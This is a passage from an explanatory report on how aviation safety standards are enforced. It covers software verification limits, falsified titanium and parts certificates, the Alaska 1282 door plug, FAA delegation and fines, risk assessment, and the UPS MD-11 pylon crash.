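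Butler and Finelli argue that testing can't show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours. If they are right, no experiment can show that a method reliably produces such programs. Researchers can compare methods on less reliable software, but the best method there may not be the best for a flight-control computer. Airliners in service are not much help either, because their makers generally follow the same standard, so there is no comparison group.

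The defenders point to the service record. Bloomfield and Rushby blame modern accidents on faulty requirements and none on failed verification. They describe the methods behind this record as "quite elementary", mainly code reviews, automated code analysis and testing. In 1993 Butler and Finelli predicted that without a major change in methods, disasters in life-critical systems were "almost certain to occur with increasing frequency". If Bloomfield and Rushby are right, that prediction failed for airliners, even though the methods stayed much the same.

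However, counting only accidents makes the record look better than it is. In August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 climbing out of Perth pitched up sharply because a software error had allowed a navigation unit to use readings from a sensor that had failed years before. Testing and certification had missed the error. The crew landed safely and nobody was hurt, so this verification failure doesn't appear in a list of accidents.

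The A320 event was not the first of its kind. In October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pitched down over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. A faulty unit had sent brief false readings of the angle of attack, and the flight-control computers' filter for such readings could not handle their timing. Australian investigators considered whether radiation had triggered the unit's fault, but could not establish that it had. Bloomfield and Rushby could fairly count this accident as a failure of requirements.

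Defects still reach aircraft in service. The FAA ordered airlines to replace versions of the A320's ELAC in 2003 and again in 2005. In September 2026, according to CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*, the agency was investigating a fault that could, in rare circumstances, disengage the automatic flight guidance during an aborted landing. Backup systems, pilots and prompt directives have kept many such defects from causing accidents, so the safety record isn't due to the standard alone.

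The record is also too short to show that the target has been met. Suppose airliners had flown 300 million hours on the same flight-control software without a catastrophe caused by it. The formula used for testing would give, with 95% confidence, an upper bound of about 10⁻⁸ per hour on the rate of such catastrophes. That bound is far lower than any laboratory test could establish, but still ten times the permitted rate.

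The critics are therefore right about the individual activities. This evidence doesn't show how many accidents MC/DC has prevented, or whether developers would do better to spend the money on reviewing requirements. The critics' case against the process as a whole is weaker, because software developed this way has flown for decades with very few catastrophes, which would be unlikely if the process did nothing.

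Strictly, though, hours in service count only for the version that accumulated them. L103+ had a service record that airlines could rely on, but L104 was too new to have much of one. EASA's July directive allows airlines to install later versions of the ELAC, each of which will start with no hours in service.

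## Enforcement in the factory and the supply chain

No factory can make two identical metal parts, whereas every A320 computer running L104 had the same program. Tools wear, furnace temperatures drift and people make mistakes, so a regulator that has approved a design still needs assurance about each part made from it. An airliner has too many parts for government inspectors to examine, so they examine the manufacturer's own system of checks. Most of the evidence that system produces is paperwork.

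### The production quality system

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality system* (2013) requires the holder of a production certificate to set up a written quality system that ensures every product conforms to its approved design and is safe to operate. The system must include procedures for keeping drawings current, controlling suppliers, calibrating measuring equipment, dealing with defective parts and auditing the factory's own work. The manufacturer must also plan for quality escapes, which are defective products that get past these checks.

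The FAA does not certify most suppliers. It holds the manufacturer responsible for what they deliver, but the rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Issuance* (2014) let the FAA conduct inspections and witness tests at a supplier's plant. A newer version, in CustomsMobile's *Quality system*, also requires a safety management system, a formal process for finding hazards and controlling risks before they cause accidents. Boeing and most other manufacturers have until May 2027 to comply.

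When a factory makes a part for the first time, it performs a first-article inspection, usually under the industry standard AS9102. Inspectors number every requirement on the drawing, including dimensions, material and finish, and record the result for each one on an early production part. If the part passes, the factory can check later ones less thoroughly, often by sampling. The factory repeats the affected checks if it changes the design, the process or the location, or if production stops for two years. Passing shows that the process can produce a good part, but later parts may still be defective.

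### AS9100 and Nadcap

Manufacturers use purchase contracts to impose two kinds of outside audit on their suppliers. The first is against AS9100, a quality management standard that adds aerospace requirements to the general standard ISO 9001. Private certification bodies audit each supplier, normally every year, and renew its certificate every three years. An auditor might check that machinists are working from the current drawing and that the company investigates its defects. The supplier pays for the audit, which gives the auditor some incentive to please the supplier.

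Nadcap is narrower and more technical. It accredits special processes, such as heat treatment, plating, welding and crack detection, whose results inspectors can't fully verify on the finished part. Large manufacturers set it up in 1990, partly so they wouldn't each have to send specialists to the same plating shop. In a heat-treatment shop, for example, a Nadcap auditor checks whether the furnace temperature is uniform and follows individual jobs from the customer's order to the final record. Engineers from the manufacturers then review the findings.

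Plating shows why this matters. It can drive hydrogen into high-strength steel, and unless the shop bakes the part soon afterwards to remove it, the steel may become brittle without looking any different. The FAA (2019) alleged that Boeing had installed slat tracks weakened in this way on about 133 airplanes because it had not overseen its suppliers adequately. (Slat tracks guide the movable surfaces on the front edge of the wing.)

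### One titanium link and its papers

The Airbus A220 hangs its engines from pylons under the wings, and each pylon has titanium links that carry load. A typical link collects its records in this order:

1. A mill melts the titanium and gives the batch a heat number. Its laboratory tests samples, and the mill issues a certificate with their composition and strength.
2. A distributor buys the metal, cuts it into smaller pieces and sells them with a copy of the mill's certificate and its own statement of conformity.
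3. A machine shop records the heat number on a job sheet that accompanies the metal through the factory. Workers stamp the sheet after each operation.
4. Outside shops may heat-treat the link or inspect it for cracks. They return it with certificates for their own work.
5. The machine shop gives the finished link a serial number and certifies that it conforms to the drawing.
6. The aircraft maker accepts the link and records which airplane it went into.

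A link sold as a spare normally also needs an authorised release certificate, such as FAA Form 8130-3 or EASA Form 1, on which an approved organisation certifies the part's status.

At each step, people rely on records signed earlier. If the mill certificate is false, everyone later in the supply chain can do their work perfectly and sign truthful records for a part made of the wrong metal.

### Falsified titanium records

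This happened to some A220 links, according to Transport Canada's *Nacelles/Pylons* (2026), an airworthiness directive dated June. Someone had falsified the certification documents for the titanium, so the links might be the wrong alloy and too weak. The directive lists 11 airplanes whose upper links need checking and 53 that may have suspect side links. Operators must replace an affected link before it reaches 8,500 flights or 17,000 flight hours, whichever comes first. A link also counts as affected if nobody can determine its serial number.

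The directive doesn't name the titanium's supplier, but the links were probably part of a case that became public in June 2024. According to ABC News' *FAA investigating how titanium parts with falsified records wound up in Boeing*, an Italian company, Titanium International Group, noticed that some titanium looked different from earlier deliveries and concluded that the papers for it seemed inauthentic. A parts supplier also found small corrosion holes in the material. Spirit AeroSystems, which made fuselages for Boeing and wings for Airbus, reported the falsified documents. The titanium had come from a Chinese supplier, starting in about 2019, and reached Spirit through several companies.

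Boeing and Airbus would not tell reporters how many airplanes contained the metal. Spirit had run more than 1,000 tests on it. Boeing said tests indicated that the metal was the correct alloy, and Airbus said its tests showed that the A220 remained airworthy. Boeing removed the parts from undelivered airplanes but left them in those already flying. Two years later, Transport Canada judged the risk serious enough to order replacements, although the long time limits suggest it doesn't expect the links to fail soon.

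The wrong metal can reach an airplane in other ways. The FAA issued *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2026) in response to notices from suppliers. It covers fittings on some Boeing 787s that may be made of the wrong titanium alloy. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that in a separate case, Italian prosecutors accused two subcontractors of using cheaper titanium and aluminium in 787 parts to save money.

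Mechanics can check the 787 fittings with a handheld X-ray device, which identifies many of the elements in a metal without damaging it. Such tests can catch a false certificate, but they can't measure the oxygen in titanium or reveal a faulty heat treatment.

### AOG Technics

The AOG Technics case also involved false paperwork, but at the other end of the supply chain, where dealers sell spares to airlines and repair shops. Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala ran the company from his home in Surrey, England. From January 2019 to July 2023 it sold more than 60,000 engine parts with forged release certificates, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*. Zamora altered genuine certificates on his computer, created false shipping records and invented employees to sign documents. The parts brought in £6.9 million, or about £115 each, so most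 must have been small. Aviation Week's *UK Serious Fraud Office Secures Conviction In AOG Technics Case* reports that many were second-hand.

The fraud came to light because an airline asked the French engine maker Safran whether a certificate was authentic, and Safran recognised it as a fake. In *Aircraft Parts Distributed by AOG Technics*, EASA told owners and repair shops to check every part from the company the same way, by asking the organisation named on the certificate whether it had issued it. The check is simple, but for more than four years it had not stopped the fraud.

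Most of the parts were for the CFM56 engine. CFM's count of affected engines rose from 96 to 126, less than 1% of the 22,600 in use (Insurance Journal, 2023). Parts had entered 16 of those engines through CFM's own operations, in three of four cases because other suppliers had unknowingly passed them on. Air Freight News' *GE, Safran find bogus parts on more jet engines in AOG probe* puts the later total at 145 engines, more than half of which operators had already removed from service. So probably no more than 145 airplanes were affected, far fewer than the number of parts might suggest.

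Airlines and manufacturers lost an estimated £39.3 million. Zamora pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison. 3FM reports that the judge called his actions a "more or less complete undermining of a regulatory framework". A case to recover the proceeds was still open that month, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *AOG Technics Ltd* (2024).

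Neither the FAA nor EASA requires a company that only buys and sells parts to hold an approval like a repair shop's. In 2024 a group of airlines and manufacturers recommended more accreditation of these dealers and the use of digital certificates that are harder to forge. Digital signatures would have made Zamora's method much harder, but they would do less against a mill or machine shop that puts its own valid signature on a false statement.

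### Alaska Airlines Flight 1282

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 as it climbed through about 14,800 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries. The airplane was almost new, and the four bolts that should have stopped the plug from sliding upwards had been missing since before delivery.

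NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces the trouble to five badly installed rivets. Inspectors at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, found them on 1 September 2023, beside the plug in a fuselage that Spirit had built. Five days later a Spirit contractor recorded that he had replaced them, but a Boeing inspector found that they were "just painted over". The contractor had confused the airplane with another one he was working on.

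So far the checks had worked. But to replace the rivets, someone had to take out the plug's bolts and open it. Boeing's procedure required a removal record, which would have listed the steps for refitting the plug and required an inspection afterwards. Nobody wrote one, although a message in Boeing's tracking system had reminded staff to do so before opening the plug.

Workers opened the plug on 18 September. The employee who usually did that job, and who had 25 years' experience with 737 doors, was on leave. None of the other four door workers the NTSB interviewed had ever opened a plug. Someone closed it the next evening, when no door team was on duty. A photograph that employees texted each other shows no bolts in the three visible bolt locations. Investigators never found out who opened or closed the plug.

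On 20 September a Boeing inspector signed off the rivet job by checking that others had signed for each step. She didn't look at the airplane, and an interior panel already covered the plug. There was no removal record, so she couldn't tell from the file that four bolts needed checking.

Boeing later found records of 62 occasions since 2018, on 28 airplanes, when staff opened or removed a plug. Each had the necessary documentation. The search couldn't find openings that nobody recorded, so it doesn't show how often the procedure failed.

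The NTSB blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight. Boeing had hired rapidly after the pandemic, and many recruits had never worked in manufacturing. Staff had struggled to comply with the removal procedure for at least ten years. The FAA had accepted Boeing's attempts to improve compliance, and the agency's records made repeated problems hard to spot. The NTSB therefore named the FAA's oversight as a contributing cause. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the deficiencies "should have been evident" to Boeing and the FAA, CBS News reports.

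The FAA grounded 171 airplanes with the same plug, and airlines began returning them to service about three weeks later. The FAA also capped Boeing's 737 MAX production at 38 a month. The NTSB made 11 new recommendations to the FAA and eight to Boeing. In December 2025 Boeing bought most of Spirit, which brought the fuselage factory under Boeing's own quality system.

### Delegation to the manufacturer's staff

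The FAA has too few people to make every finding itself. Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), it lets a company run a unit whose members act on the agency's behalf. These delegates may approve test plans, find that a design complies with a rule or issue airworthiness certificates. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that doing all this work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. Delegates also often know the design better than a government engineer could.

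But the company employs these people, and it loses money when they delay a delivery. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers as its delegates. Under ODA, companies chose the members of their own units. The House committee's criticism of delegation in the MCAS case led Congress to change this arrangement in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020:

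- The FAA must approve new unit members at companies that design airliners.
- A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who interferes with a unit member's work breaks federal law.
- FAA advisers must be available to unit members, who can take concerns to them directly.
- The FAA must review key assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates findings that depend on them.

The Act also set up an expert panel to examine Boeing. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had made retaliation against members less likely, but that managers could still punish them through pay or the order of layoffs.

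The FAA (2025) later alleged that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a member to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, although the member had found that the aircraft did not comply. The alleged violations in that penalty case occurred between September 2023 and February 2024, well after the reforms. A legal ban on interference gives members grounds to refuse, but colleagues can still pressure them.

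The FAA took back the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. Since late September 2025, Boeing's delegates and FAA inspectors have issued the certificates in alternate weeks.

The Alaska airplane weakens the case for ending delegation. It left the factory with the bolts missing even though FAA inspectors were issuing the certificates for all new MAXs at the time. Independence can protect inspectors from pressure to ignore a defect they have seen, but it doesn't help them find one hidden behind a wall panel.

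### Sanctions

The public never sees most enforcement. An FAA inspector records a finding, the company proposes a correction, and the FAA checks the result and closes the case. Companies are more willing to report problems when reporting doesn't always lead to a fine. But the FAA handled the problem with Boeing's removal procedure largely this way, and it persisted for a decade.

The stronger measures range from fines to the loss of a certificate:

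| Measure | Actual use | Amount or duration |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | Boeing, 2015, after 13 FAA investigations | $12 million, plus $5.4 million in 2021 for breaking the terms |
| Proposed fine | Boeing, 2019, weakened slat tracks | Over $3.9 million |
| Proposed fine | Boeing, 2025, quality violations and pressure on a delegate | $3,139,319 |
| Withdrawal of delegated authority | 737 MAX airworthiness certificates | 2019 until a partial return in 2025 |
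| Production cap | 737 MAX | 38 a month from January 2024, raised to 42 in October 2025 |
| Suspension of a type certificate | DC-10, 1979, after a crash in Chicago | 37 days |
| Revocation of a repair certificate | Xtra Aerospace, 2019 | Permanent |

Xtra Aerospace had supplied the angle-of-attack sensor that gave the false readings on the Lion Air 737 MAX.

The fines are tiny for a company of Boeing's size. The fine proposed in 2025 covered hundreds of violations, and the FAA said it had used its maximum legal authority. Boeing's revenue in 2024 was about $66.5 billion, and at that rate it takes in the amount of the fine in roughly 25 minutes. It paid Alaska Airlines about $160 million in initial compensation for the grounding, roughly 50 times the proposed fine.

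A production cap can cost a manufacturer far more, because airlines pay most of an airplane's price on delivery. It also addresses a likely cause of the violations, the pressure to build faster than the workforce can manage. But Boeing struggled in 2024 to build the 38 MAXs a month that the cap allowed, and reached that rate only in May 2025, so for more than a year the cap mainly prevented Boeing from planning a faster recovery.

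The FAA has not revoked Boeing's production certificate. Revoking it would stop deliveries to airlines around the world and leave thousands of suppliers without work, so Boeing has little reason to expect it. The threat of revocation is much more credible against a small repair shop. For a large manufacturer, the FAA's most useful powers are those it can apply gradually, such as limiting the production rate or sending its own inspectors to do the delegates' work.

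Prosecutors handle criminal cases. In 2021 Boeing was charged with conspiring to defraud the FAA over MCAS, but avoided trial by accepting conditions for three years. The door plug blew out two days before those conditions were due to expire. The US Justice Department later decided that Boeing had broken the conditions, but in 2025 it agreed not to prosecute in return for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. A judge dismissed the case that November.

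## Enforcement in service: from a cracked part to a mandatory inspection

Most defects that appear in service occur without anyone breaking a rule. A part might crack sooner than its designers calculated, and a mechanic in one hangar finds it. Other airlines are protected only if the mechanic's report reaches the manufacturer, the manufacturer's engineers judge the danger correctly, and the regulator orders action when advice isn't enough.

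### Reports and notices

US airlines must send the FAA a service difficulty report when they find certain defects, such as structural cracks beyond the manufacturer's limits. The type certificate holder must separately report some failures, including significant fatigue or corrosion damage to primary structure. FAA engineers can search the airlines' reports for trends. But witnesses at an NTSB hearing in May 2026 described sparse reports with inconsistent part names and codes, according to AVweb, so a search can easily miss related cases.

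Boeing handles defects through a continued operational safety process, in which an internal board decides whether an event is a safety issue. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) gives figures from an FAA manager. Boeing sends the agency about 4,000 reports a year under this process and classes about half as potential safety issues. Between 50 and 100 of the reports, at most about one in 40, lead to airworthiness directives. The FAA therefore relies heavily on how Boeing's engineers describe and sort the reported events.

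The manufacturer also chooses how to tell operators, generally using a service letter for information, a service bulletin for a notable safety matter and an alert service bulletin for a potentially critical one. If the FAA intends to make a bulletin mandatory, its engineers first review the text, following the FAA's *Service Bulletins Related to Airworthiness Directives* (2014). The wording matters because a directive can make every step in the bulletin legally binding. In 2008 American Airlines cancelled about 3,000 flights after FAA inspectors found that it had not secured some wiring exactly as a directive required. Manufacturers can now mark the steps that are essential for compliance, which leaves airlines some freedom with the rest.

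### The FAA's risk assessment

A group of FAA specialists, the Corrective Action Review Board, decides whether a defect makes an airplane unsafe. For airliners, engineers prepare a recommendation using the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which the FAA introduced in 2011. Before then, according to a draft FAA policy statement, the agency had formal guidance only for engines and relied mainly on engineering judgement for the rest of the airplane.

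The method follows the chain of events from a defect to an accident. In simplified form, for a part that wears out:

expected deaths = expected failures × chance that nobody finds the failure × chance that it then causes an accident × deaths per accident

Suppose engineers expect a bracket to break on eight airplanes before the fleet retires. Inspectors would miss half of the breaks, one in 20 of those would cause a crash, and a crash would kill 90 people on average:

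8 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 90 = 18 deaths

Engineers calculate the risk to the whole fleet and the risk to an individual on a flight. They need both because a fleet of only ten airplanes may have a small total risk even though each flight is dangerous. They also estimate the risk during the period when airlines are making the repair, which helps the FAA set a deadline. The FAA's *TARAM Handbook* contains guideline risk levels for comparison, but the board makes the decision.

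Advisory Circular 39-8, the older guidance for engines, gives such levels for the severe class of event, which includes the loss of an airplane. It allows an expected 0.1 events across the fleet during the repair programme, and a risk of 4 × 10⁻⁶ on any one flight. This per-flight risk is thousands of times what the FAA would accept in a new design. The agency tolerates it for a limited time because grounding a fleet for every defect would be impractical.

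The result depends on uncertain inputs. The House committee later disclosed that in December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, an FAA analysis using TARAM estimated that the 737 MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its life if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The FAA had already issued a directive on pilot procedures. It let the airplane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash came three months after the analysis.

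Congress then commissioned a review of the method. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found no explicit guidance on how decision-makers should treat uncertainty in the results. The FAA has since addressed the subject in *Order 8110.107B Chg 1*. It also published a draft revised handbook for public comment in March 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025).

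### UPS Flight 2976

On 4 November 2025 a UPS cargo flight took off from Louisville, Kentucky, for Honolulu. As the MD-11's nose lifted, its left engine tore away with its pylon, the structure that attaches the engine to the wing. The airplane rose only about 30 feet (9 metres) before it hit buildings beyond the runway. All three pilots and 12 people on the ground died, one of them 51 days later.

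The rear of each pylon hangs from the wing by two metal lugs. A steel bearing, made of a ball inside a ring called the race, sits in a hole through both lugs and lets the joint move slightly. A bolt through the bearing connects the lugs to the wing.

The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* reports that the race had broken into two pieces. Fatigue cracks had started around its whole circumference, at the edge of a groove on the inner surface, and covered about 75% of the fracture surface. The remaining metal had broken from overload. Evidence at the hearing indicated that the broken race no longer spread the load evenly, so the lugs developed fatigue cracks and then both failed.

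The NTSB had not published a final report by early October 2026, so the probable cause was still officially undetermined. Insurance Journal's *UPS Never Required Detailed Inspection of Part That Failed in Louisville Crash* (2026) gives late 2026 or early 2027 as the likely publication date.

### Principal structural elements

A principal structural element (PSE) carries a significant share of the loads in flight or on the ground, and its failure could destroy the aircraft. Secondary structure carries only local loads and should not cause a catastrophe if it fails. The label determines how much scrutiny a part gets, as the severity classes do for systems.

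Rohr, the company that supplied the MD-11's pylons, made this judgement when McDonnell Douglas was developing the airplane. It classed the lugs as PSEs but not the bearing between them. (In AVweb's *Guest Post*, a former Boeing safety engineer writes that not all the pylon lugs were PSEs, but Boeing's testimony was that these lugs were.) The two parts touched each other and came under very different rules:

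| | Lugs | Bearing |
|---|---|---|
| Class | PSE | Not a PSE |
| Damage tolerance analysis | Required | Not required |
| Main inspection | Special crack-detection methods, first due at 19,900 flights | Visual checks of the mount, normally every 60 months |
| Status of the inspection | Mandatory airworthiness limitation | Part of the ordinary maintenance programme |

The bearing is deep inside the mount, so mechanics have to remove the engine to examine it closely. With the engine in place, they could recognise a broken race only when its two halves had slid out past the faces of the lugs. The visual checks therefore could not find a bearing that had cracked but not yet broken. Relying on them is acceptable only if a broken bearing does no serious harm before the next check.

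### Ten earlier failures

Investigators found ten earlier cases of broken races on MD-11s. Aviation Week gives details of several, and they include damage to the lugs from the start:

| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Race broken in half and a lug bent, leaving a gap of 0.032 inches (0.8 mm) between the lugs | Boeing recommended a new bearing at once and a new bulkhead later; investigators found no sign of a safety review |
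| August 2007 | Broken race on a FedEx airplane | FedEx reported it to the FAA; Boeing approved the repair but may not have known that the race had broken |
| September 2007 | Broken race and cracked lug after 6,058 flights | Boeing's board decided it was "not a safety issue" |
| May 2008 | | First service letter |
| By early 2009 | Three more reports, one from UPS and another with a deformed lug | Boeing treated the UPS case as an extension of the 2007 one |
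| February 2011 | | Second service letter, listing four failures on three airplanes |
| June 2020 to December 2022 | Three more failures | Nobody reported the last one to Boeing or the FAA |

Boeing learned of seven of the ten failures and the FAA learned of four, but only two were known to both. Together they knew of nine, but neither had enough information to see the full pattern. NTSB board member Tom Chapman said operators should have reported all ten to the FAA, while FAA officials testified that four failures over many years would not have shown a trend (NTD's *NTSB Hearing on UPS Cargo Crash Reveals Systemic Gaps in Aircraft Safety* (2026)).

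In the 2007 review, Boeing told the FAA that a broken bearing would not make the lug joint fail. Its analysis predicted that cracks in the lugs would barely grow, and that if one lug did fail, the other would hold. But a broken bearing race could damage both lugs, so they were not independent backups.

Boeing also relied on inspections. Operators were supposed to do a general and a detailed visual check every 60 months each, staggered so that someone would look at the mount every 30 months. UPS's programme scheduled both every 72 months, and mechanics had last done them on the accident airplane in 2021. They had done a lubrication task in October 2025, weeks before the crash.

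Boeing redesigned the bearing to remove the groove. In the 2011 letter, it recommended replacing unserviceable bearings with the new version but still allowed operators to fit the old one. It repeated that a broken bearing would not endanger the flight and did not mention the damaged lugs.

McDonnell Douglas had taken a different view in 1980. Jeff Guzzetti, the former investigator, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the company had called this kind of bearing failure a "safety of flight condition" in a service bulletin that year. The year before, a DC-10 had lost an engine and pylon on take-off from Chicago, an accident investigators blamed on improper maintenance. Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, and it is unclear whether the people who wrote the later letters knew about the bulletin.

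### The inspection limit that Boeing extended

The lugs still had their own mandatory inspection. In 2014 Boeing asked the FAA to delay the first inspection from 19,900 flights to 29,260, in a request covering 104 principal structural elements on the MD-11. The change would let airlines combine more of their heavy maintenance and keep airplanes in service longer. The FAA approved the request, which Boeing supported with a fatigue calculation from certification. An FAA witness later said the agency relies on the applicant for such data, according to AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design* (2026).

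The accident airplane had made 21,043 flights. Under the original limit, mechanics should have inspected its lugs at least 1,143 flights before the crash. They might have found cracks, but nobody has established when the cracks began. The original limit was already hard to defend, because it was more than three times the age of the airplane whose lug had cracked in 2007.

### What Boeing, the FAA and UPS said

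Scott Hirsch, who directs fleet operations at Boeing's airliner division, testified that he did not understand how his predecessors had decided which cases to report. Boeing no longer has the analysis of the 2002 failure. Hirsch said the company would report all these cases today. Boeing staff also admitted the bearing should have been a PSE, according to STAT Times.

Melanie Violette, an FAA technical adviser, said the agency had misunderstood how the joint would fail, expecting one lug to break visibly while the other carried the load. She also said the 2007 report had reached the FAA's process without the information that a lug had cracked, which might have changed the decision. Another FAA witness agreed that the bearing should be a PSE, because its failure could weaken the lugs.

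UPS engineers had reviewed both service letters and decided to do nothing more, the investigator in charge confirmed in Claims Journal's *NTSB Says UPS Didn’t Act After 2011 Boeing Letter on Defect* (2026). UPS blamed Boeing's letters, which David Springer, a senior UPS engineering director, said had made the problem sound "almost benign". Boeing had added a check for a displaced race to the maintenance manual, which explains how to do a job. But UPS said in its written submission that Boeing never added the check to the planning document, which operators use to decide which jobs to schedule.

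ST Engineering's San Antonio subsidiary, which did the 2021 inspections, replied that UPS had asked its mechanics to check for corrosion but not for a failed bearing. It also pointed to a contradiction in Boeing's advice, since Boeing had called the existing inspections sufficient while saying that the requirements for the bearing needed to change.

UPS can reasonably argue that it did not know how severe the problem was, since Boeing knew about the damaged lugs and did not mention them. Its defence on the inspection is weaker, because it knew that a race had broken on one of its own airplanes and could have adopted Boeing's new check without an order.

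### How a wrong classification protects itself

In a risk assessment, engineers multiply the number of failures by the chance that a failure leads to an accident, among other factors. Boeing had in effect set that chance at zero for the bearing, so another broken race added nothing to the calculated risk.

The other safeguards depended on the same judgement. The bearing needed no damage tolerance analysis because it wasn't a principal structural element. Boeing sent operators service letters because it saw no danger, and UPS took no action because they were only service letters. Boeing filed a new failure under a case it had already closed. Most of these decisions would have been reasonable if the original classification had been right, and they would have saved effort for more serious defects.

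A record without accidents could not justify such confidence either. If each broken race had a 26% chance of causing the loss of an engine, ten could still break without one about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

So the ten failures were compatible with a risk as high as one in four. After the crash, inspectors found broken races on three more UPS airplanes. That makes 14 known cases on MD-11s, one of which (about 7%) involved the loss of an engine. Other broken bearings may have gone unnoticed, which would make the true proportion lower, though not zero.

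Classifying every bearing and bracket as a PSE would make inspectors spend time on thousands of harmless parts, and removing an engine for an inspection creates chances for error. It would be more practical to reopen a part's classification whenever it fails in a way that the original analysis did not predict. The bent lug in 2002 would have met that test. Under its present agreement with the FAA, Boeing would also open a separate case for each similar event, which could prompt the agency to review them sooner.

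### The 737's pickle forks

In September 2019 Boeing told the FAA that workers modifying a heavily used 737 had found cracks in its pickle forks, fittings that help join the wings to the fuselage. Boeing had designed the forks to last more than 90,000 flights, but the cracks appeared in airplanes that had flown far fewer.

Within about a week, the FAA issued a directive giving airlines seven days to inspect any 737 of this generation that had made at least 30,000 flights. Airlines had to inspect those with between 22,600 and 30,000 flights within the airplane's next 1,000 flights. By 10 October airlines had inspected 810 airplanes and found cracks in 38, or nearly 5%. They took the cracked airplanes out of service for repair, and none had crashed because of the defect.

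A pickle fork was clearly essential, so the FAA did not wait for a trend. The discovery still involved luck, because workers found the first cracks while modifying the airplane, not while inspecting it for cracks. Regulators can also recognise a danger but act too late. The FAA had proposed inspecting the CFM56-7B's fan blades but had not finished the order when the fatal Southwest accident happened.

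### Back to the design rules

Four days after the Louisville crash, the FAA prohibited all MD-11s from flying until operators had inspected and corrected them using a method the agency approved. On 14 November it added the DC-10 and MD-10, which have similar pylons, bringing the total to 167 airplanes on the US register. The FAA issued these directives without waiting for public comment or for investigators to establish the cause. It must identify an unsafe condition to issue a directive, but it doesn't have to explain the condition fully.

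FedEx resumed MD-11 flights on 10 May 2026, with new bearings and more frequent inspections. It must now replace the bearings every 4,000 flights, well before the 6,058 flights at which a mechanic found the cracked lug in 2007. UPS had already retired its MD-11s.

These measures correct one family of airplanes. To change what all manufacturers must show, the FAA has to amend Part 25 or its guidance, as it did for wiring eleven years after TWA 800. The NTSB can recommend such a change but can't order it. At the hearing, the NTSB asked about the rules on pylons. FAA witnesses said that current design requirements assume a pylon may separate in certain emergency landings and focus mainly on preventing fuel spills. The requirements were not written with the loss of an engine during take-off in mind.

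The NTSB is studying why the MD-11 failed to climb after it lost its left engine. The flight recorder captured small disturbances in the tail engine's speed, while the right engine sped up and then held steady until the last few seconds. UPS told investigators that the crash was inevitable once the pylon separated. If the study supports that view, any part whose failure could release a pylon during take-off should be a principal structural element (PSE), however small it is.

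## How much of aviation's safety the standards explain

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists three fatal accidents, including the UPS crash in Louisville, in 2025, when jets made 33.1 million flights. Technical standards help explain this low accident rate, but so do pilot training, air traffic control, incident reporting and airline operating rules, and their effects are hard to separate.

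### The accident record

The organisations that publish accident rates count different airplanes and different events. ICAO covers scheduled commercial flights by airplanes above 5,700 kilograms. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), adds charter flights but leaves out most accidents with only minor damage. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) and Boeing's summary cover only jets, nearly all of them Western-built. In the table, IATA's fatal accident rate and both Boeing rates come from dividing accidents by flights.

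| 2025 | Fatal accidents | Per million flights | All accidents | Per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | 4 | 0.11 | 85 | 2.2 |
| IATA | 8 | 0.21 | 51 | 1.32 |
| Airbus | 3 | 0.09 | Not counted | Not counted |
| Boeing | 3 | 0.09 | 36 | 1.1 |

Airbus and Boeing left out the year's worst accident, the June crash of an Air India Boeing 787 that killed 260 people, because investigators had not established its cause.

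A single year is a poor guide to how safe flying is. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that Boeing counted four deaths on board jets in 2017, and that the Lion Air crash alone killed 189 people the following year. The accident rate given by ICAO (2025) rose from 1.87 per million departures in 2023 to 2.56 in 2024, then fell in 2025.

The long-term fall in accident rates is much clearer. Airlines had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. The sociologist John Downer, in a review of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, calculates that the same rate would now mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year. The improvement has continued, and Boeing's fatal accident rate for 2016 to 2025 was 60% lower than for the previous ten years.

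### What the standards could have prevented

Design standards act most directly on failures of the airplane itself. Airbus puts 5% of fatal accidents from 2005 to 2025 in this category, which includes faults in manufacture and maintenance. Loss of control in flight accounts for 32%, while running off a runway and flying a working airplane into terrain account for 18% each. In Boeing's tables, system or component failures caused 5 of 31 fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025, or 16%. The British regulators who derived the one-in-a-billion limit had assumed that hazards in the design of systems caused 10% of severe accidents, a reasonable guess given that it lies between the Airbus and Boeing figures.

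The categories are rough, however. Boeing's regional tables list the Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crash as a system failure. They list no system failures for Asian airlines, so the Lion Air crash must be in another category, probably loss of control, even though MCAS pushed the nose down on both flights.

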